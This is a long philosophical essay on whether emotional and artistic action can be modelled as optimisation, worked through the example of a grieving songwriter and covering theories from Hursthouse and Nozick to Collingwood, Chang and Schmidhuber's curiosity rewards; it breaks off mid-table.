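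Christopher Bennett (2021), in *The Problem of Expressive Action*, adds that if expressive actions depended on this sort of make-believe, they should seem foolish once we noticed it. A hug, for example, might be a way of imagining that we can solve all of a friend's problems, but people who know they can't still think it right to hug her. Goldie offered his explanation only for some expressive actions, so the hug does not refute it. But the hug suggests that his explanation is wrong for the songwriter, who knows that her brother will never hear the song and sees no reason to stop.

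### Letting the emotion explain the action

In "Explaining Action by Emotion" (2003), Sabine Döring drops the requirement that an action be explained by a belief and a desire. On her view, an emotion presents its object in a certain way and involves a feeling that can move people to act. Fear presents something as dangerous, which gives the frightened person the aim of avoiding it. Grief presents a death as a loss, which nothing the mourner does can undo. Grief therefore gives her no aim, but the feeling can still move her to act.

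This is a good description of the night after the funeral. However, Scarantino and Nielsen object that many feelings don't move us at all, such as the feeling of a ceiling fan blowing through one's hair. They add that Döring doesn't explain why emotional feelings are different. They also have two arguments against the belief-desire account itself.

Scarantino and Nielsen first argue that a belief and a desire are not sufficient to make an action emotional. Suppose another widower feels no grief but has a fetish for his dead wife's clothes, and regularly rolls around in them. He has the same desire and belief as the grieving widower, so these can't explain what makes the grieving widower's action emotional. They also argue that the belief and desire aren't necessary. A man enraged at a dog that attacked his daughter goes on shooting it long after it is dead. If he were acting on a desire to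 kill the dog and a belief that shooting would kill it, he would have stopped. One could say that he also wanted to keep shooting, or that emotional desires are unusually impulsive, but they reply that adjusting the desire to fit whatever people do makes the account trivial.

The example of the two widowers shows less than Scarantino and Nielsen claim. Smith used the belief and desire to explain why the rolling is an action, and both widowers are acting. He would mention the grief to explain the difference between them. They answer that it isn't enough for grief to be the source of the desire, because emotional actions have features of their own, such as haste, neglect of relevant information, and trembling or a racing heart. Those features are a good reason to count the emotion as a further cause of the action, but they don't show that the widower has no desire to roll around in the clothes.

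In their own theory, an emotion is a tendency to pursue a certain goal ahead of others. The goal of shame, for instance, is to hide, and the goal of love is to be close to someone. People usually have some control over whether and how they pursue these goals. Many of Hursthouse's actions then turn out to have aims after all:

| Action | Relation to the emotion's goal |
|---|---|
| Ruffling someone's hair out of love | Achieves physical closeness |
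| Jumping for joy | Shows others that one is ready to join in with them |
| Gouging a photograph out of hatred | Achieves the goal symbolically, since the photograph represents the person |
| Kicking a door after an upsetting call from one's boss | Neither achieves the goal nor symbolises it |

Scarantino and Nielsen explain the last two by borrowing the idea of displacement from the study of animal behaviour. A male stickleback that meets a rival at the border of their territories is inclined both to attack and to flee, but instead it starts digging. Displacement also occurs when something prevents an animal from doing what it is motivated to do. The widower can no longer be close to his wife, so he gets close to her clothes. Scarantino and Nielsen think love moves him more than grief does, because grief mostly makes people withdraw from the world.

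By the same reasoning, the songwriter played her brother's guitar that night because she could not be close to him. This is harder to say of the months that followed. Someone who compares forty versions of a line over several weeks is neither acting hastily nor neglecting information, so by Scarantino and Nielsen's criteria she is hardly acting out of emotion. The aims they propose don't always fit simpler cases either. Müller and Wong, in *Which emotional behaviors are actions?*, observe that people ruffle each other's hair when they are already in a close embrace and could hardly get closer. They also doubt that people normally jump for joy to communicate, even if such jumping evolved because it communicated something.

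### Doing justice to a loss

Bennett (2016), in *Expressive Actions*, begins with a more deliberate example. When his grandfather died, the funeral director asked whether he and his brothers would carry the coffin or leave it to the staff. They decided to carry it. It was the custom, and they thought their mother would want them to. But Bennett thinks these reasons leave out why carrying it seemed right. It was almost the last thing anyone could do for his grandfather. It brought him to the end of a journey, and it required his grandsons to be steady when that was difficult. They carried the coffin to do justice to their loss, and doing justice to it was not a means to anything else.

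On this view, an expressive action has a standard of success even though it isn't supposed to have any further effect. This explains why the songwriter keeps crossing things out, which the other replies do not. Suppose she writes that her brother is at peace now. The line rhymes, and it would comfort their mother, but he died angry and frightened, so she crosses it out. If the song were only an outlet for her feelings, or a substitute for being near him, it would be hard to say what was wrong with the line.

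Bennett later argued that people have expressive reasons, which are different from reasons of self-interest, duty or good consequences. In principle, someone who acts for an expressive reason can say what made the action seem fitting, and may still endorse it after thinking it over. People can also be wrong about such reasons. In the *Iliad*, Achilles grieves for Patroclus, whom Hector killed, and drags Hector's corpse behind his chariot. Bennett interprets this as more than grief, arguing that Achilles treats Hector as less than human because he can't accept that Hector has inflicted a defeat on him. The action expresses Achilles' view of the situation very well, but in that view his own pride has almost displaced Patroclus. The songwriter could make a similar mistake if her song turned out to be mostly about how sensitive she is.

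Bennett does not claim to explain everything people do out of emotion, and he thinks his account is implausible for fear. Müller and Wong would narrow it further. They think that people often kick things just to vent their anger, and that attacking a photograph satisfies an aggressive desire symbolically. They also find it odd to say that people jump for joy in order to do justice to good news. They prefer Bennett Helm's suggestion that an action can have a point without being a means to an end. Jumping for joy is itself the celebration, not a way of bringing one about. Similarly, writing the song may be part of mourning her brother.

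If this is right, Davidson's original account can accommodate the song, because it requires only that an agent favour some kind of action and believe that her action is of that kind. The songwriter wants to mourn her brother truthfully and believes that writing this verse is a way of doing so. She need not believe that the verse is a means to anything. The song is still a problem for philosophers who think that every action is a means to an end. The shouting remains a better example for Hursthouse, since the songwriter had no opinion that night about whether it was a good way to mourn.

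### Valuing people and valuing outcomes

Some theories of rational choice already account for expression. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that what we primarily value is mostly people, animals and things, and that we value them in different ways, such as loving, respecting, admiring or merely using them. On her view, an act is rational if it adequately expresses the attitudes it makes sense to have towards them. Outcomes usually matter because we value the people, animals or things they affect. For example, I want a sick friend to recover because I care about her. Expressing that care adequately normally involves trying to help, so Anderson's theory does not recommend empty gestures over effective ones.

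Suppose a car company offers to buy the songwriter's finished song for an advertisement. On Anderson's view, she could reasonably refuse because selling it would treat a song about her brother's death merely as something to use. A modeller can represent this by giving each such sale a utility of −1. But suppose the company says it will buy songs from two other bereaved writers if she refuses. Selling leads to one sale, with a utility of −1, and refusing leads to two, with a total utility of −2, so the model implies she should sell.

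If she still refuses, the modeller can count only the sales she makes herself. Selling is then worth −1 and refusing 0, which fits her choice. But it would be a mistake to infer that she is trying to keep her own record clean. Anderson would say that she refuses because of what her brother means to her, and that this is also why the sale deserves a penalty in the model. The utility function can represent her refusal, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

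### Nozick's symbolic utility

Robert Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, and again in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), took a different approach, which was to add what an act symbolises to the calculation of its value. He combined three quantities:

- Causal expected utility weights each outcome by how likely the act is to bring it about.
- Evidential expected utility weights each outcome by how likely it is given that the agent performs the act, even if the act is only a sign of that outcome.
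- Symbolic utility is value that an act has because of what it stands for.

Decision theorists disagree about whether causal or evidential expected utility is the right guide when the two conflict. As Reason's *Evolution in Action* explains, Nozick thought that nobody could be completely confident in either, and so he gave some weight to both. The decision value of an act A is

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

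where each W is the weight on the quantity that follows it.

Take the songwriter's earlier choice between the song, worth 200 if it comes together and 20 if it doesn't, and the advertising work, worth 100. Suppose she now thinks that the song has only a 40 per cent chance. Its causal expected utility is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 20, or 92. But she also thinks that the writers who go on with a song tend to be the ones with enough material. Going on would not give her any more material, but it would be a sign that she had it, and would raise her estimate to 50 per cent. The evidential expected utility is therefore 110. Finally, suppose that going on stands for keeping faith with her brother, which gives it a symbolic utility of 40, and that the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3:

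| | Causal (× 0.5) | Evidential (× 0.2) | Symbolic (× 0.3) | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on with the song | 92 | 110 | 40 | 80 |
| Take the advertising work | 100 | 100 | 0 | 70 |

Without the symbolic utility, the song would have a value of 68 and she would take the advertising work.

Nozick's most important point here is that symbolic utility need not be proportional to the probability of any result. If going on with the song stands for keeping faith with her brother, it does so however likely the song is to fail. To see the effect, suppose that the causal and evidential estimates agree, so that both equal 20 + 180p, where p is the chance that the song comes together. We can then work out how high p must be before she should go on:

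| Symbolic utility of 40 | Decision value of the song | She should go on if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.7 × (20 + 180p) | 44 per cent |
| Only if the song comes together | 0.7 × (20 + 180p) + 12p | 41 per cent |
| For going on at all | 0.7 × (20 + 180p) + 12 | 35 per cent |

If the symbolic utility of going on were above about 187, she should go on even if she were certain to fail. Symbolic utility can therefore make sense of hopeless gestures. It can also help explain why people support tough drug laws despite having good evidence that the laws don't work, if they see the laws as symbols of opposition to drugs.

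Ordinary expected utility theory can reproduce a fixed bonus of this kind. We can count going on with the song as part of both possible outcomes and add about 17 to each, making them worth 217 and 37. She should then go on if p is above 35 per cent, just as before.

Symbolic utility is harder to imitate when it depends on the probabilities themselves. Suppose that keeping her brother's guitar safe is worth 100 to the songwriter, losing it is worth 0, and never gambling with it is worth another 40 because of what that stands for. For simplicity, ignore the weights. If she keeps the guitar at home, the total is 140. If she lends it to a friend with a 1 per cent chance of losing it, the total is 99, and with a 2 per cent chance it is 98. The first percentage point of risk lowers the total by 41 and the second lowers it by 1. In expected utility theory, every percentage point must lower the total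 by the same amount if the only outcomes are "safe" and "lost", so her preferences violate the independence axiom. Nozick suggested that symbolic utility might explain some of the ways real people depart from the theory.

A modeller can again repair this by distinguishing "safe and never risked" from "safe after a gamble". However, this makes the songwriter's utilities harder to measure. Frank Ramsey showed in the 1920s how to work out people's utilities from their bets, but his method requires bets on something they don't care about in itself, such as the fall of a coin. If the songwriter thinks that betting the guitar on anything would betray her brother, we can't infer from her refusal to bet how much she values the guitar apart from the betrayal.

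### Whether the dispute is about reward

Hursthouse does not deny that people who kick doors in anger want to kick them. A utility function can represent this as a preference for kicking the door over leaving it alone, whether or not the person believes the kick will achieve anything. Smith, Goldie, Döring, Bennett, and Scarantino and Nielsen could all accept a reward function that gives the songwriter a high reward for the night of shouting and for every morning spent on a truthful line. They would still disagree about why she did these things, so their dispute is about what kind of explanation is correct. Symbolic utility does raise a question about what rewards can represent, but only when an act's meaning depends on something the outcome's description omits, such as whether she took a risk.

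The dispute does bear on the stronger claim that the songwriter is maximising something in her mind. That claim is implausible for the shouting on the night after the funeral, because she wasn't comparing options. It is much more plausible when she compares forty versions of a line and keeps the best. She would then have to be maximising how well the line does justice to her brother's death, which she often can't judge until she has written it.

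## Can an artist optimise for an end found only in the making?

In *The Principles of Art* (1938), R. G. Collingwood argued that an artist cannot be working out the means to an end, because she doesn't know what the end is until she has reached it. If he was right, it is hard to see what the songwriter could be optimising for when she works on a line.

### Craft and expression

Collingwood contrasted art with craft, which he defined as the power to produce a preconceived result by controlled action. *The Meaning of Craft*, an extract from his book, lists six features that crafts usually have. The most important here is that a craftsman plans first, so he knows what he is going to make before he makes it. This knowledge must also be precise, so someone who sets out to make a table somewhere between two feet by four and three feet by six is not a craftsman.

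A work of art can begin without a plan. A poet may make up verses on a walk, and a sculptor playing with clay may find it turning into a little dancing man. Collingwood also denied that poets have a raw material. Heine said that he made his little songs out of his great sorrows, and Collingwood agreed that poets convert emotions into poems. But he argued that this is different from converting iron into horseshoes, since otherwise a blacksmith could make horseshoes out of his desire to pay the rent.

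On Collingwood's own account, someone who is about to express an emotion knows only that something is disturbing her. She finds out what it is by expressing it. His argument is roughly this:

1. To work out the means to an end, a person must know beforehand what the end is.
2. The artist's end is to express a particular emotion.
3. She doesn't know what that emotion is until she has expressed it.
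4. So she can't work out the means to her end, and expression has no technique.

Collingwood described expression as an effort directed at an end that the artist cannot foresee. She wants to get one particular emotion clear, and clarifying a similar one won't do. The songwriter could have told her friend on the first day that she was grieving, but "grief" applies to many people's feelings, and she is trying to find out what is peculiar to hers.

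This also suggests a reason for refusing the drug. Collingwood distinguished expressing an emotion from getting rid of it. A man who imagines kicking someone downstairs may work off his anger. If he instead puts his anger into bitter words, he stays angry but feels less oppressed, because he now knows what he feels. The songwriter would be in a similar position after finishing the song, whereas the drug would dull the feeling she is trying to understand.

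### Planned works, technique and judgment

Collingwood accepted that many works of art follow plans, and thought that the greatest works probably always involve some planning. But he argued that unplanned works are also art, so planning can't be what makes something art. He also claimed that an artist, insofar as she is one, can't set out to write a comedy, a tragedy or an elegy, because she would have to know the emotion in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood's Aesthetics* finds this consequence too severe. The songwriter is a counterexample, since she knew from the beginning that she was writing about her brother's death, even though she didn't know how the song would go.

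An end can therefore be definite in one respect and open in another. *The Croce-Collingwood Theory of Art* (1956) gives the example of Edgar Allan Poe, who kept an effect on his readers in view throughout the writing but still had to feel his way towards a poem he could not foresee. Step 1 of Collingwood's argument is true of a joiner's detailed specification but much less plausible for an aim like Poe's, because a writer can look for whatever will frighten people without knowing what it will turn out to be.

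Step 4 raises a different problem, because artists use technique. Wills (2010), in *Collingwood on Art, Craft and All That Jazz*, points out an apparent contradiction between Collingwood's claim that expression has no technique and his claim that technique serves art. The philosopher Aaron Ridley replies that Collingwood denied only that technique is the essence of art. Wills accepts this but asks what technique contributes. In jazz, a standard supplies a melody and a chord progression, and a player can choose scales to suit the chords, which is a choice of means to an end, but neither the standard nor the scales determine the solo.

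In electronic music, the individual steps are even more calculated. A producer who filters out unwanted frequencies knows exactly what the filter is for. But after many such steps, she may hear something unexpected and decide to pursue it. Wills suggests that expression begins with such discoveries, but leaves open how they guide what she does next. Either way, an artist can optimise many steps without a plan for the whole.

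The most important objection is that if the songwriter doesn't know what she is trying to express, she can't tell that a line fails to express it. Collingwood thought any serious theory of art had to explain how an artist can tell. He answered that she remembers what it was like to express herself successfully on other occasions and notices that this time is different. He added that she can get this wrong, because someone who is avoiding an emotion fails to express it and, for the same reason, can't properly tell that she has failed.

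His answer allows for optimisation. If the songwriter can tell that one line is better than another, she can look for better lines without being able to describe the best one. Collingwood mentioned a possible signal, the relief that comes with successful expression. But maximising relief would be risky, because the false line about her brother being at peace, which she was right to cross out, might bring her some relief too.

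### Pulled by a goal or pushed by each step

Vincent Tomas contrasted artists with riflemen in "Creativity in Art" (1958). A rifleman knows what the target is and what would count as hitting it, but an artist who knew her target that exactly would already have finished creating. Yet Tomas thought artists are in control of what they do, because they can sense when they have gone wrong. He described inspiration as kicking the artist whenever she makes a mistake, so that she tries something else in the hope of avoiding another kick.

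In "On the Creation of Art" (1965), Monroe Beardsley rejected both theories on which something drives the artist, such as an emotion that needs expressing, and theories on which a goal or problem guides her. He thought the unfinished work mainly controls the process, because each stage suggests some continuations and rules out others. On his view, a poet revising a line is deciding whether she wants to mean what she has just written, rather than checking it against something she already meant.

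Neither view excludes optimisation, which does not require a picture of the finished product. In a method called hill climbing, a program makes a small change, keeps it if the score goes up and undoes it if the score goes down. The songwriter could work like this, changing one word at a time and keeping whatever sounds better. She might get stuck with a song that every small change makes worse, though a complete rewrite would improve it. But hill climbing does need a score, and Tomas and Beardsley differ over where the score comes from. Tomas's kicks suggest a standard that existed from the start. If Beardsley is right, the poet may be settling the standard as he goes.

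In *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit*, Kauppinen (2021) distinguishes guiding aims, which include a blueprint, from aspirational aims, which don't. People state aspirational aims in evaluative terms, such as "a beautiful painting" or "an insightful poem". They can adopt such an aim without knowing what would achieve it, and may refine it as they pursue it. A songwriter who wants to write "a song that does justice to my brother" has an aspirational aim. Whether she can optimise for it depends on which of three things is happening as she works.

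### Looking for an unknown song by a fixed standard

She may have a settled standard and simply not know which song meets it. Optimisation has no difficulty with this case. Suppose her best draft so far scores 6, and the next is equally likely to score 2, 5 or 9. Only a 9 would be an improvement, so the expected gain from one more draft is

⅓ × (9 − 6) = 1

She should write it if she would spend a morning's work to gain 1 point on the same scale. If it scores 9, she should stop, because another draft from the same range could not score higher. She can follow this rule without knowing what a 9 would sound like.

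The rule assumes a supply of drafts. Berys Gaut does not count exhaustive search as creative, and gives the example of Charles Goodyear, who is said to have discovered vulcanised rubber by trying every option in turn. Kauppinen thinks that successful artists stand out by noticing possibilities, as when a painter sees that a few strokes would make a smile enigmatic, and that effort cannot guarantee such moments. An optimiser can treat these moments as lucky draws and work out how long to wait for one. This explains artistic talent poorly, but it can be a good explanation of why someone keeps trying.

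### Finding out what one's standard is

Collingwood describes an artist who does not know what emotion she feels, so she is also unsure what a successful song would have to express. Optimisation can model this too if the emotion stays the same while she investigates it.

Suppose the songwriter thinks it equally likely that what she mainly feels is sorrow or anger. A tender song would be worth 8 if it is sorrow and 2 if it is anger, and a harsh song the reverse. If she had to choose now, either would have an expected value of 5. She could instead write a trial verse and see whether it rings true. If her reaction were always correct, she would go on to write the right song and get 8. If it were correct four times out of five, she could expect

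0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8

The trial verse is then worth up to 1.8 to her, even if she throws it away. Artists do a lot of trial work like this. Wills cites the psychologist R. Keith Sawyer's example of a film in which Picasso paints one idea over another for five hours, then says he will have to discard the canvas. Sawyer thinks the time wasn't wasted, because Picasso had found ideas he could use in his next painting.

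In this case she can fail to recognise a good line when she writes it, which could not happen when she already knew her standard. She may reject a line in March because she thinks she is sorrowful, and see in June that it was the most accurate thing she had written.

It is uncertain whether Collingwood thought the emotion stays the same when the artist expresses it. *Feeling, Emotion, and Imagination*, a defence of his theory, reports John Dilworth's dilemma. If the emotion stays the same, the artist has only learned something about herself and has not created anything. If it changes, she has not expressed the emotion she began with. The first half of the dilemma is weak, because she may have to make a new song to discover an old feeling. *Feeling, Emotion, and Imagination* also suggests a reply, that expression might help people know better what in some sense they already knew, as Collingwood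 thought philosophy does.

But Collingwood also wrote that the artist's "knowing of himself is a making of himself". If the songwriter partly makes what she claims to discover, she may end with a different standard from the one she started with.

### When the work changes the standard

Suppose that at first she wants the song to be truthful about how her brother died. Draft A describes his last week in hospital. Then she writes draft B, about a day when the two of them got lost on the way to the sea, and working on it changes her mind about what the song should do. She now wants it to show what he was like. The drafts score as follows:

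| | Old standard | New standard |
|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 6 | 3 |
| Draft B | 4 | 8 |

A is better by the old standard and B by the new one. She might try to combine them by giving the old standard a weight w and the new one the rest:

Value of A = 6w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 3w

Value of B = 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

The drafts tie when 3 + 3w = 8 − 4w, which gives w = 5/7, or about 71 per cent. She should choose A if the old standard has more weight than this, and B if it has less. But neither standard determines the weight. She will prefer a weight that leads to A if she judges the possible weights by the old standard, and one that leads to B if she judges them by the new. A third standard for choosing between the two would need its own justification.

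She might try to avoid the problem by aiming for whatever she will rate most highly at the end. This is optimisation, but it is a terrible way to choose. If she never wrote B, she would finish A and give it 6 by her old standard. If she wrote B, she would give it 8 by her new one, so the rule favours B. By the same rule, she should spend a month writing verses for greetings cards if that would leave her so easily pleased that she gave everything 10.

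A defender of optimisation can answer that a utility function may rank whole histories, including changes in the artist's standards, as in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues. The function can rank a history containing a hard-won change of mind above one containing a month of greetings cards. This is correct, so changing standards do not prevent a modeller from fitting a utility function to her behaviour. But if she had such a ranking from the beginning, her deepest standard never changed, and she was only finding out which song satisfied it. If she had no such ranking, her preferences were incomplete, and the modeller has to supply one, along with a weight that she had not settled on.

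It is also hard to know when a standard has changed. When the songwriter drops A and takes up B, she may have adopted a new standard or discovered that she had misunderstood her old one, and an observer would see the same behaviour either way. In the second case, her old scores were mistakes and she should give them no weight. She may not be able to tell the difference herself, since people naturally describe any change of mind they approve of as a discovery.

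### Choosing for someone one has not yet become

L. A. Paul discussed decisions of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most. Having a first child is often both. Paul argued that people can't choose such an experience in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how good it would be to live through, because they can't imagine one of the outcomes well enough to value it. If the experience will change their preferences, they also don't know whether to use their present preferences or their future ones.

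Paul suggested that we can choose such an experience to find out what it is like and who we will become. This fits the songwriter, who might go on with B to see where it leads. A utility function can include the value of discovery, but it can't determine how much discovery is worth to her compared with the song she already knows how to finish.

Elizabeth Harman replies that we can often rely on what other people tell us. Someone deciding whether to have a child can ask people who have children. The songwriter can ask other bereaved writers whether they were glad to have finished, which should give her a rough idea of how she might feel, but they can't tell her much about what she would come to value by writing this particular song.

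Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) keeps expected utility and proposes that a person maximise the expected value of a weighted average of her past, present and future selves' utilities. The calculation for the two drafts is a simple version of this. Pettigrew does not think that one set of weights is right for everyone. He discusses considerations that affect the weights, such as how closely someone is connected with a future self and what she owes to past selves whose sacrifices still benefit her. The songwriter might give her old standard extra weight because an earlier self turned down paid work to pursue it.

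The method also requires a common scale for the different selves. A person's choices don't fix the scale of her utilities, so we could double the new scores, to 6 for A and 16 for B, and still fit her choices. The drafts then tie when the old standard has a weight of 5/6 instead of 5/7. At a weight of 0.8, the doubling switches the recommendation from A to B. Pettigrew proposes looking for differences in value that we have reason to think have stayed the same, and using them to line up the scales. If the songwriter cares about a good night's sleep exactly as much as she used to, we could measure both standards against that. If we could find such a fixed point, it would give us a common scale, but it wouldn't determine the weights.

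### Growing into a standard

Talbot Brewer and Agnes Callard describe cases in which the person was trying to reach the later standard from the start. Weighing the two standards against each other treats them as rivals, which does not fit these cases.

In *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009), Brewer called some activities dialectical, such as philosophy, friendship and good conversation. Beginners see only part of the value of these activities. They see it more clearly with experience, and this changes how they carry on. Two friends who knew beforehand exactly what they would get from an evening's conversation would have little need to talk. Brewer used such activities to criticise the idea that to desire something is to want to bring about some state of affairs. A person drawn to a conversation senses something good in it, but she would struggle to describe the state of affairs that would satisfy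 her.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard looked at people who are trying to acquire a value, such as a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. He doesn't yet love the music as he hopes to, so he may need the prospect of a good mark or a bar of chocolate to keep him listening. But the mark isn't his whole reason for being there. Callard thought that he acts on what she called a proleptic reason, one he knows is an inadequate version of a reason he will understand better later. She also objected to treating a change like this as the result of a single decision, because the student works at it over months or years and his grasp of the value grows as he goes.

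This gives the songwriter a reason to prefer B. If she was trying all along to understand what her brother's life and death meant, and her new standard reflects a better understanding, then having once held the old standard gives her little reason to weigh it. She doesn't need a weighted average of the two. The problem is telling growth from mere change, because a later self's approval of a change doesn't show that it was an improvement. If she had taken the advertising work instead and come, after several years, to prefer a catchy hook to a truthful verse, she would have considered her old standard naive.

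Brewer and Callard can answer that some values are more worth having than others, and that people can be wrong about whether they have acquired one. But if there is a better standard for the artist to grow into, she is discovering something that does not depend on her, much as she might discover whether she was sad or angry. An optimiser that was uncertain about the right standard could represent this, at least in outline, by putting some probability on each candidate and treating her experience as evidence. The hard part would be deciding what counts as evidence, because her judgment of that may change too.

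### Making a reason by commitment

Ruth Chang offers an account of cases where there is no better standard to discover. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), she argued that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". One of her arguments compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart clearly surpasses Talentlessi, an imagined very bad artist, so the two are comparable. Chang then imagines a series of slightly better artists, each improving on the last in a single respect, with Michelangelo at the end. She thought that such a small improvement can't turn someone who is comparable with Mozart into someone who is not. If so, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. Yet neither seems more creative, and they don't seem equally creative either, since a slightly better Michelangelo would not obviously surpass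 Mozart.

The drafts tie when the old standard has a weight of 5/7, and raising A's score by 0.1 on both standards would then make A better. If the drafts were instead on a par, so small an improvement might not settle the choice, as with the clumsy rhyme in her blunt draft. We can imitate parity by supposing that every weight on the old standard from 0.6 to 0.8 is reasonable. At 0.6, A is worth 4.8 and B 5.6. At 0.8, A is worth 5.4 and B 4.8. Adding 0.1 to both of A's scores does not make A better than B at every weight in the range.

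In later work Chang argued that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to choose one of them by committing herself to it. The songwriter might decide that this will be a song about who her brother was. She commits herself to that choice, which makes it different from reporting a preference she already had or tossing a coin. If her commitment adds 1 to the value of B, then B is worth between 5.8 and 6.6, which is more than A at every weight in the range.

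In "Human in the Loop!" (2024), Chang argues that AI designers usually assume that of any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Their systems therefore cannot recognise a hard choice, and will treat it as an easy one or break the tie arbitrarily. She recommends building systems that can recognise parity and hand such choices to people, who can commit themselves to one of the options.

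Her critics dispute both parts of the theory. John Broome argued that apparent cases of parity are cases of vagueness, in which it is indeterminate which option is better, as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Chang replied that we can settle a vague case by stipulation, but that it seems wrong to settle a hard choice that way. Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts parity but analyses it in terms of preferences, so that two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. His analysis is similar to using a range of reasonable weights, and it suggests that a formal model can represent parity without much trouble.

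The power to create reasons is more controversial. Joseph Raz thought that when the reasons on each side don't defeat each other, people may simply choose without a further reason. Bratman had warned earlier against letting intentions create reasons, since anyone could then make a foolish plan reasonable by adopting it. Chang's restriction avoids the worst cases, because a commitment can count only when the other reasons don't settle the choice, so the songwriter could not use one to justify a plainly worse draft.

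The conclusion about machines is a sound criticism of systems that force every pair of options onto one scale, but it is weaker as a claim about what optimisation could ever do. A program could keep a range of weights, detect that neither draft scores higher under all of them, pick one, and add 1 to that draft's score from then on. The program's scores would then match the songwriter's. Chang would say that the program had only picked a draft, whereas the songwriter had put herself behind hers. Chang would then have to explain what putting oneself behind a draft involves, apart from choosing it and treating it differently afterwards.

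## What do computational models of curiosity, novelty and play capture?

The songwriter can tell that some mornings have taught her more than others, even before she can say what her song should do. Several computer scientists have tried to turn this sense of having learned into an intrinsic reward. An agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own learning or experience, for instance from how much it has just found out or how unfamiliar a situation is, so nobody has to pay or praise the agent.

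### A reward for learning something

Schmidhuber (2008) proposed in *Driven by Compression Progress* that curiosity, science, jokes and art all come from a drive to compress experience. Compressing a record means storing it in fewer bits by exploiting some regularity in it.

Suppose a listener stores a tune of 100 notes at 8 bits a note, which takes 800 bits. She then notices that 25 of the notes repeat the opening phrase. Those notes took 200 bits, and she can replace them with a 20-bit instruction to play the opening again. The record shrinks to 620 bits, and her reward is the number of bits saved:

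reward = bits before learning − bits after learning = 800 − 620 = 180

Both figures have to be for the same record, because if she compared yesterday's record with today's longer one, she would lose reward just for having heard more music.

| Experience | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tune in which she has just noticed a pattern | 800 | 620 | 180 |
| The same tune once she knows it | 620 | 620 | 0 |
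| Pure noise | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Sitting in the dark | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In Schmidhuber's theory, the most beautiful of several comparable things is the one an observer can store in the fewest bits, but a thing interests her only while she is learning to store it in fewer bits. This explains why she would choose neither a song she has just heard ten times nor one whose rhythm and harmony are completely strange to her. It also explains why Schönberg's twelve-tone music appeals more to people who have studied its rules.

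On this theory, an artist does much the same as a listener, except that she makes the things in which she finds the patterns. After hundreds of failed attempts, Schmidhuber discovered a simple geometric scheme for drawing a face, and he describes how rewarding this was. Artists may also want money and praise, but in this theory those are external rewards.

The same tune earns a reward of 180 one day and nothing the next, so a reward that depends only on the tune can't represent this drive. The agent also needs access to what it has already learned, which is why Schmidhuber requires the part of the system that chooses actions to observe the state of the part that compresses. Observing that state provides the kind of memory that lets a reward function represent a preference for matching panels.

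The theory fits some of the songwriter's work well. Suppose she remembers that her brother refused to ask for directions on the day they got lost, and then sees that he refused to ask the nurses for help in the same way. One trait now accounts for two memories that had seemed unrelated. Schmidhuber thinks art often makes connections like this, and that people may feel the progress without knowing which memories have become simpler. The theory also gives her a reason to cross out the line about her brother being at peace. The line is short, but she has to account for everything she remembers, so she would need to store his anger and fear separately as exceptions.

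The theory gives the songwriter no reason to choose her brother as a subject. Saving 180 bits by spotting a pattern in a bus timetable would bring her the same reward. Schmidhuber sets aside the song that someone loves because it reminds them of their first kiss, and attributes its appeal to external reward. He allows an agent's total reward to be the sum of external and intrinsic parts. The songwriter's love for her brother would then belong to the external part, which the theory does little to explain.

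The evidence that human curiosity works this way was also thin when Schmidhuber wrote. A related measure of surprise had predicted some patterns in where people look, but much of the other evidence was anecdotal, such as his own grin when he learned to juggle. He proposed asking people to rate how much they enjoyed themselves as they learned to predict a sequence, to see whether their enjoyment peaked when they were improving fastest and vanished when they had nothing left to learn.

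### Captured by noise

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, received a reward for making prediction errors. The idea was that a large error means there is something to learn, which is false of noise. Suppose an agent watches two screens, one with a pattern it can learn and one with static, and makes ten guesses at each viewing:

| Viewing | Wrong guesses, pattern | Wrong guesses, static |
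|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 3 | 5 |
| Third | 1 | 5 |
| Fourth | 0 | 5 |

If each wrong guess earns 1, the pattern yields 9 and the static yields 20, so the agent will watch the static forever. In 1991 Schmidhuber instead rewarded the agent for improving its predictions. The pattern then yields 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and the static yields nothing.

This is a good answer to the objection, but it requires the agent to distinguish what it cannot learn from what it has not learned yet. The digits of π look random to a program that searches only for simple statistical patterns, although a short program can generate all of them. The 1991 agent made the distinction by learning to forecast its own improvement. Such a forecast depends on past experience, so someone who relied on it might give up on a difficult song a week before starting to make progress. Schmidhuber persisted through hundreds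 of failures with little progress to reward him. The theory can explain this if he expected progress later, but it is hard to find evidence of that expectation other than his persistence.

### A score for being different

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried a simpler reward, for doing something that no earlier attempt had done. They used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that generates many candidate designs, keeps those with the highest scores and varies them to produce the next generation. The score usually measures how close a candidate comes to some goal. In their method, novelty search, it measures how much a candidate's behaviour differs from the most similar behaviours so far:

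ρ(x) = [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the new behaviour, d is the distance measure, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbours of x. The algorithm looks for neighbours in the current generation and in an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they appeared. If k is 3 and the nearest neighbours are at distances of 10, 12 and 14, the score is 12. Once the archive contains several behaviours almost identical to x, repeating x scores close to 0.

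Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes. The goal-based algorithm scored each robot by how near the goal it finished, while novelty search scored it by how far it finished from where other robots had finished. The harder maze had dead ends close to the goal, and a robot had to move away from the goal to reach it.

| Maze | Runs solved by goal-based search | Runs solved by novelty search |
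|---|---|---|
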